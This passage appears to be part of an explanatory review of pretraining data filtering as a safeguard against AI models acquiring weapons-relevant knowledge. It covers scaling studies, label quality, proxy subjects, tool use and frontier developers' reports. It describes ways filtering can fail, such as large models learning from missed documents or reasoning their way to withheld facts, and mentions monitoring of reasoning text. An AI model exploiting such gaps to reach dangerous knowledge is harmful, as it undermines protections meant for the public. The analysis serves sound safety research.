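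A 7-billion-parameter model might still learn nothing from those 11 documents, because they would be about 1.4 trillion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues estimated that a model of that size loses the whole gain from one exposure within at most 1.1 trillion tokens. A much larger model might retain more between exposures, but they did not test one.

Rathi and Radford warn that scaling could be "U-shaped", with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and then less effective, because very large models could learn from the few examples the filter misses. They recommend extending the scaling experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

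Label quality also matters. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Roland and colleagues tested a more severe failure at 800 million parameters by leaving half of the training data unlabelled. Specialised documents in that half stayed in the corpus, and the filtered model did as well on the "removed" subjects as a baseline 85% of the way through its training.

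Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, because larger models can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data. But in Rathi and Radford's tests, it also somewhat reduced performance on everything else.

Good labels may be harder to get for frontier models. Rathi and Radford got their labels from language models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling.

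### How well do small runs predict large ones in general?

Small runs usually, but not always, show which corpus will be better at larger scale. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this with 25 corpora and models of up to 1 billion parameters, using three seeds. Ranking the corpora at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted the better of two corpora at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

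Small models gave the wrong result in one of the five comparisons, even though the larger models were less than seven times their size. The test also measured the overall quality of each corpus, whereas a withholding experiment measures particular knowledge. The direction of a large effect, such as the medical one, should be safer to extrapolate to larger models than a close ranking, but the size of the effect is not.

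Some conclusions about data change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, depending on the language model's size, using no filter can work best. Those filters are meant to improve the model, unlike filters for hazardous text, but the result shows that a filter chosen with small models may be the wrong choice for large ones.

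### What small runs leave untested

Small baseline models are often too weak to test. Rathi and Radford tried their medical exams on models below 1.8 billion parameters and got no useful signal because the unfiltered models did so badly. Even at 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on ordinary web text did poorly, so the researchers switched to training on educational web pages.

Many studies therefore measure loss, which works for models of any size. Roland and colleagues measured only loss in their scaling experiment. They note that loss predicts task performance well but may be an incomplete measure.

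Tests that use questions mostly measure recall. A practical task, such as planning an experiment or finding out why one failed, combines many facts with judgment and general reasoning. Filtering might harm performance on such tasks more than it harms recall, because one missing step can spoil the whole task. Or it might harm performance less, because a capable model can work around gaps. Rathi and Radford criticize existing tests for either requiring abilities that appear only in large models or measuring knowledge instead of capability.

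The models in these studies also work without tools. A model that can search the web does not need to remember a fact, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt. A larger model would presumably use such information better. A test without tools can therefore show where a model's stored knowledge came from, but it is weak evidence of what someone could do with the model.

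Long reasoning raises a similar problem, because a model might work out a missing fact step by step. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in this for developers, because a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer writes much more text about it, which gives monitoring software more chances to detect it.

The proxy subjects may also be easier to remove than the real ones. Medicine is a large field with its own vocabulary, and Rathi and Radford's classifier marked nearly a fifth of the documents as medical. Knowledge about weapons is a small part of biology, chemistry and physics, and much of it overlaps with ordinary science. Based on earlier studies, *Open Technical Problems* says that filtering an entire field of science seems to give lasting protection, while filtering a niche subject does not.

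Finally, developers train their models further after pretraining to follow instructions and solve problems. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between removed and retained subjects.

### What frontier developers report

Frontier developers have the compute to test these questions directly, but they have published little. In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote publicly, but briefly, that the company had looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it.

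Filtering out only information directly related to such weapons had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought further research could improve these results, but that this would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that detect dangerous requests and answers, partly because it can update them quickly.

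Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but replied that it left out the details needed to judge it:

- how much the dangerous abilities fell compared with neighbouring, harmless knowledge
- whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages
- whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or trained the models further on safe data to make up for losses
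- whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts
- whether Anthropic ran these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones

The question about replacement documents matters because, in O'Brien's experience, replacing the removed documents with general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. O'Brien also pointed to the near-chance WMDP scores in *Deep Ignorance*.

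Neither account settles whether filtering fails at scale. Wei gave no model sizes or scores, so the small effects could have come from the models' size, a narrow filter or difficult tests. O'Brien's evidence comes from a model far below the frontier and from multiple-choice questions with known shortcuts. They also judged filtering by different standards. Wei wanted models that stay unhelpful even with tools, while O'Brien focused mainly on models that anyone can download, where a developer's classifiers offer no protection.

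Wei's report that narrow filtering has small effects fits the smaller experiments in one respect. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a filter aimed at harmful information reduced above-chance accuracy by only about a third. A large model that has learned the surrounding chemistry and biology may need very little from the withheld documents. On that reading, the effect is small because they overlap with those fields, and a larger model would make better use of the overlap.

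Anthropic is also cautious about scale in its published documents. It worked with Roland and colleagues on a method that stores each specialised subject in its own removable part of the model, and the results closely matched filtering at every size they tried. Anthropic has not tested the method at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, it calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

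According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biology from the pretraining data of a model it released for download. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for experiments like hers but avoid revealing how they pretrain their models, for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. Measuring such a filter's effect would require an unfiltered model of the same size, trained in the same way, and published scores for both.
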